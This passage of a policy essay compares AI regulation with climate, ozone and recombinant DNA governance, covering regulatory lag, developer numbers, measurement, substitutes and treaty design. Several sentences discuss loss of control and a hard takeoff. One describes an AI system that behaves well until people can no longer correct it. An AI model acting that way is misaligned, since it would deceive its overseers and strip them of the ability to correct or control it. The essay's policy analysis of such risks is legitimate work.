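*Notes from the other existential risk*, by a climate campaigner, says that climate change has billions of emitters, while AI has a handful of leading laboratories and "a dozen or two states that matter, at least for now". This should shorten the lag, since a government can bring every important developer together. The White House did so in September 2026, when the heads of six companies signed its accord. But the accord is voluntary, so it is better evidence that having few developers speeds up promises than that it speeds up laws. A few rich companies can also organise against a law more easily than millions of small ones.

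*The AI Risk Spectrum* argues the opposite, that AI involves more diverse actors than climate change does. This claim is hard to defend for the most capable models, but more plausible once a developer lets anyone download a model. In a passage the campaigner quotes, researchers at GovAI, an AI policy institute, argue that controlling development becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows, so the advantage of having few developers may be temporary.

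Rivalry between states will probably lengthen the lag. Just Security's *The Tragedy of AI Governance* describes most states as wary of strict rules because they fear driving innovation elsewhere. Bregman makes the same argument against a moratorium, saying that if California stops data centers, companies will build them in Texas, and if Texas stops them too, in Abu Dhabi. Countries also tried to leave the cost of climate policy to others, but a country that ignored Kyoto gained cheaper energy, while one that wins an AI race may gain military power.

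This difference fits the record so far better than any other. The EU and California passed laws despite the fear of losing business, but governments have been slower to negotiate with each other over AI than they were over climate.

But rivals can change their policies. The campaigner recalls that many people in the climate movement treated China as a wrecker because it refused binding targets for years. China now makes over 80% of the world's solar panels and installs more renewable capacity than all other countries combined. It is still the largest emitter, though, and it made these investments largely for its own benefit, so they are weak evidence that it would accept limits on AI.

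### What nobody can yet measure or fix

*To Address AI Risks, Draw Lessons From Climate Change*, an essay that mostly favours the comparison, concedes that global warming can be measured objectively, while AI's abilities, and especially its risks, cannot. This should lengthen the lag between warnings and legislation, because a law needs a quantity to limit. The EU uses the number of computing operations, but nobody can convert that number into an amount of danger.

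*The success and failure of the Montreal Protocol* summarises work by the economist Scott Barrett on why an uncertain limit also makes a treaty harder. If every country knew exactly how much pollution would cause a disaster, a treaty could give each one a share that applied only if all of them joined. No country would gain by exceeding its share, because it would bring the disaster on itself. If the limit is uncertain, each country is tempted to assume that the safe amount is at the high end of the range, and together they may exceed the actual limit. AI has a severe version of this problem, since nobody knows how capable a system must be to escape control.

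The climate case also shows that a good measurement is not enough to bring about prompt action. Keeling had shown by 1960 that carbon dioxide was rising, but the Kyoto Protocol did not come into force until 45 years later.

The lack of a proven remedy should lengthen the lag too. A government can tell a power company to replace coal with wind or solar power, but there is no equally capable model known to be safe that could replace a risky one. Early climate policy also lacked an affordable substitute. *To Address AI Risks* reports that solar panels in 1975 cost about 400 times the recent price. The essay expresses doubt, however, that safe AI will ever outcompete unsafe AI as solar power has outcompeted coal. This is probably too pessimistic about ordinary faults, since customers do not want software that disobeys them. The doubt is more convincing for a system that behaves well until people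 can no longer correct it, because customers would notice nothing wrong before then.

Some researchers think the remedies are closer than this suggests. In *Is AI safety the new climate change?*, Dahlgren argues that both problems now need political will more than technical solutions. She quotes Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, who once thought that preventing misalignment would take deep new insights. He now thinks researchers know of about 40 measures, "none of which seem that hard", that would remove much of the problem. If he is right, a law could require those measures now. Pachocki's September warning about growing AI systems at full speed was much less hopeful. Both could be right, because the 40 measures might make today's systems much safer without making it safe to grow them at full speed.

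They would also be cheap compared with rebuilding the world's energy supply, and *To Address AI Risks* gives this as a reason to expect faster progress on AI risk. But the main drawback of a strict rule would be the delay to a useful product, and the campaigner points out that nobody claimed fossil fuels would cure cancer.

### Gradual and sudden damage

Legislators often act after damage they can see, and a gradual danger gives them more chances to do so. Yampolskiy compares global warming to a "soft takeoff", in which AI grows more capable over years. A "hard takeoff", in which AI becomes vastly more capable almost at once, would be like 100 degrees of warming in a week. If people lose control of AI that way, there may be no smaller disaster beforehand to prompt a law, so the lag between warning and legislation should be longer.

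The effect may be modest, because visible damage has not prompted much climate law. The campaigner lists Hurricane Sandy in 2012, Pakistan's floods in 2022 and the European heatwaves of 2026, none of which led to a response proportionate to the problem. The essay uses the writer Roman Krznaric's explanation that a crisis produces rapid change only when there is also a disruptive movement and a set of ideas ready to replace what has failed. By this account, the July 2026 break-ins happened when AI policy had plenty of ideas but no broad movement.

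A late law may achieve less against sudden damage than against gradual damage. Each additional tenth of a degree of warming does more harm, so a climate law passed 20 years late still prevents some of it. A law passed after people have permanently lost control of an AI system might prevent none of the resulting harm. This difference applies only to irreversible disasters such as loss of control. A late law would still help against fraud or job losses caused by AI.

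### A precedent chosen with hindsight

People remember the climate warning because it proved right. Few remember warnings about dangers that never appeared, so almost any famous warning will seem to show that governments should have listened. Suppose that 20 out of 100 warnings are right, and that people remember 90% of those but only 10% of the wrong ones. They will remember 18 right warnings and 8 wrong ones, and conclude that about 70% of warnings are right when only 20% are. These numbers are invented, but any similar difference in memory would make warnings seem more reliable than they are.

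*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), the advice Governor Newsom requested after his veto, uses the oil and tobacco industries as historical cases. Both misrepresented evidence about real dangers. The report adds that the comparison is not meant to suggest that AI companies have the same motives or that AI will follow the same course.

The climate case can show how companies and governments behave when a warning threatens something profitable, but it can't show how likely an AI catastrophe is, because someone chose it knowing how it turned out. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), which reviews the other popular comparison, finds that writers often use it for purposes that don't depend on similarity, such as learning what would not work for AI. *Analysis of key AI analogies*, which examines seven comparisons including climate, recommends against relying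 heavily on any one of them, because this leads to blind spots and overconfidence.

In the summer of 1974, scientists issued a warning about the ozone layer that proved right and one about genetic engineering that proved exaggerated. The two cases are a useful check on the climate comparison.

### The ozone layer, 1974 to 1987

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases in spray cans and refrigerators, would drift into the upper atmosphere and release chlorine. The chlorine would destroy ozone, which protects people from ultraviolet rays that cause skin cancer. Nobody had observed any damage, but the United States still restricted non-essential uses of CFCs three years later, as Grundmann (2012) points out in *Ozone Histories of Convenience*. Governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol in 1987, 13 years after the warning, and it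 came into force in 1989.

The American restrictions of 1977 are a better example than the treaty of a rule made before any observed damage. Scientists reported the ozone hole over Antarctica in 1985, before the treaty was signed, and it was much larger than anyone had expected. Its cause was still disputed, according to *World Ozone Day*, published by the German research institute IDOS. But Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, overstated the case when he later told the Senate that the treaty was preventive action against "speculative future dangers" (Benedick 2005).

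The lag from the first thorough expert case was 15 years for ozone, 12 for AI and 26 for climate. However, the Montreal Protocol required industrial countries to halve CFC production by 1998, according to MIT Technology Review (2007), and governments later tightened it into a ban. The AI Act contains no comparable limit.

Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar, attributes the Montreal Protocol's success to national self-interest. In *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007), he argues that the United States expected to gain so much from protecting its own citizens that cutting CFCs would have been worthwhile even if no other country had joined. The best-known estimates suggested that it would lose under the Kyoto Protocol even if every country complied. Grundmann replies that cost-benefit analysis did not decide the matter. In his account, officials and scientists pushed the treaty through despite resistance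 in President Ronald Reagan's White House, with help from American manufacturers who wanted their European competitors to face the same restrictions. He thinks Sunstein retold the story to suit a lesson for President Barack Obama.

Grundmann's warning also applies to AI. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023) cites the CFC treaty as a precedent for a worldwide moratorium on advanced AI, while *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) uses the same treaty to discuss data center emissions.

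The two accounts of Montreal agree that substitutes made it much easier. According to Dialogue Earth, DuPont had about a quarter of the world CFC market in the late 1970s and patented a process for making the leading alternative in 1980. Maxwell and Briscoe (1997) argue in *There's Money in the Air* that regulation offered DuPont new and more profitable markets just as CFCs were becoming less profitable. The treaty also restricted trade in the chemicals with countries that stayed out, so those countries found the chemicals harder to buy as more producers joined.

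| Question | Ozone | Climate | AI | AI is closer to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How many producers? | A few chemical companies | Billions of emitters | A few leading developers | Ozone |
| Is there a substitute? | Yes, within about a decade | Yes, but expensive for decades | None with the same abilities and proven safety | Climate in its early years, or worse |
| What would producers lose? | One product among many | Most of their business | Most of the business at OpenAI and Anthropic, less at Google | Climate |
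| Who would be harmed? | People in the producing countries, among others | Poorer countries most | Everyone, including the developers | Ozone |
| Can members restrict trade with outsiders? | Yes, in a few chemicals | Hardly, since almost all goods involve carbon | Yes for advanced chips, hardly for software | Between the two |

AI therefore has few producers, which helped in the ozone case, but it lacks a substitute like the one that won over the CFC producers. By Bregman's figures, the United States has 74% of the world's computing power for AI and China has 14%, so American rules alone could reach most of it. The American share of CFC use in the mid-1970s was smaller, at almost half of the world total, according to Sunstein. The row on harm matters for Sunstein's argument because whether the United States would gain by acting alone depends on how likely it thinks a catastrophe is, weighed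 against the disadvantage of losing its lead.

A company that wants rules to hurt its rivals can still help to produce good ones. Critics accuse AI companies of having this motive. DuPont had roughly the same motive in the ozone case, and it helped to produce the most successful environmental treaty so far. A developer that found a reliable way to make AI safe might want that method made compulsory for the same reason.

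Self-interest later delayed part of the ozone treaty. American farmers defended methyl bromide, a poison they used to sterilise soil, and won exemptions wherever a ban would cause "significant market disruption". According to *The success and failure of the Montreal Protocol*, the exemptions postponed the ban by several years, although the chemical proved fairly easy to replace.

### Genetic engineering, 1974 to 1976

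In July 1974 Paul Berg and other American biologists asked scientists to suspend certain experiments that combined DNA from different species. They feared that harmless microbes might acquire genes that made them resist antibiotics, produce toxins or cause cancer. Many scientists protested, but the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* records that everyone observed the moratorium. In February 1975 about 150 scientists met at Asilomar in California and agreed to resume the work under strict rules, which the National Institutes of Health issued as guidelines in 1976, two years after the warning.

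Berg and Singer (1995) reported in *The recombinant DNA controversy* that, after 20 years, researchers had done millions of experiments without any documented harm to public health. They added that the prevailing view was that those who had seen no risk at all were right. Precautions cannot explain this record, because most of the experiments were by then unregulated. Berg and Singer had both helped to organise the Asilomar meeting, which makes their admission more credible.

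Berg and Singer, who helped organise Asilomar, still defended the decision to act. Scientists had very little data in 1975, and strict guidelines helped them avoid a restrictive national law. The guidelines were also easy to relax as evidence came in, and Berg and Singer recommended the same approach for other uncertain dangers. But they may understate how much the delay harmed research, since they do not estimate its effect.

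The 2023 letter on AI did not lead to a pause, as the biologists' call on genetic engineering had. Berg's group asked colleagues to stop work in which few companies had yet invested, and the first products did not appear until the 1980s. By 2023, the leading AI developers were already competing for customers. This suggests that the speed of a response depends more on how much the people who have to stop would lose than on whether the warning is right.

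### Lessons for AI, and doubts about them

*To Address AI Risks* advises campaigners to plan for decades of work. It credits the Inflation Reduction Act, the large American climate law of 2022, to organisations that had spent years developing policies and getting to know politicians. It recommends building similar organisations for AI before anyone agrees on what they should propose. This advice assumes that the really serious risks are not close. If they are, planning for decades is poor advice. *Notes from the other existential risk*, written by a campaigner, doubts that AI safety has time to build the kind of scientific consensus that reassured policymakers about climate.

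One of the campaigner's lessons is to pursue adaptation alongside prevention. In 1992 Al Gore called faith in adaptation "a kind of laziness", and preparations for a warmer world started late in many of the places that needed them most. For AI, adaptation could mean stronger defences against hackers or new diseases. The lesson applies better to misuse of AI than to loss of control over it.

The World Economic Forum's *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI* (2026) recommends a more specific tool, emissions trading. Since 2005 the EU has capped the emissions of many industries and let companies trade permits. The system began badly because regulators issued too many permits, but the emissions it covers have since fallen by about 47%. It would be difficult to copy for AI because the risk is harder to measure. A tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage whoever emits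 it, but the same amount of computing power could train a harmless model or a dangerous one.

*Four Lessons from Energy and Climate Policy for Governing Artificial Intelligence*, an article in *Resources* magazine, suggests that governments put some of the profits from AI into a permanent public fund, as Alaska and Norway did with oil money. Such a fund might help people who lose their jobs, but it would not make a model safer.

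Writers also disagree about whether an AI body should copy the IPCC. Chatham House's *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI* (2023) considers the IPCC a better model for an AI agency than the nuclear inspectorate. The Competitive Enterprise Institute, an American think tank that favours free markets, opposes the idea in *Creating An IPCC For AI Would Be A Historic Mistake*. It cites critics who call the IPCC too pessimistic, prone to groupthink and open to governments that pack its panels with allies. The charge of pessimism is weak for temperature, since past projections have erred in both directions. The charge about governments has more force, but the governments that pressed hardest on the IPCC in 1995 wanted a milder text. The International AI Safety Report also gives governments no vote on its wording.

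A treaty on AI would also have to keep its members. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) finds that the exit clauses in the ozone treaties are almost identical to the one in the Paris Agreement, except that a country must wait four years to withdraw instead of three. No country has ever left the ozone treaties, while the United States has left Paris twice. The clauses are too similar to explain the difference. Members of the Montreal Protocol had cheap substitutes for the chemicals it phased out and would have faced trade restrictions if they left, and a treaty on AI would need some equivalent of both.
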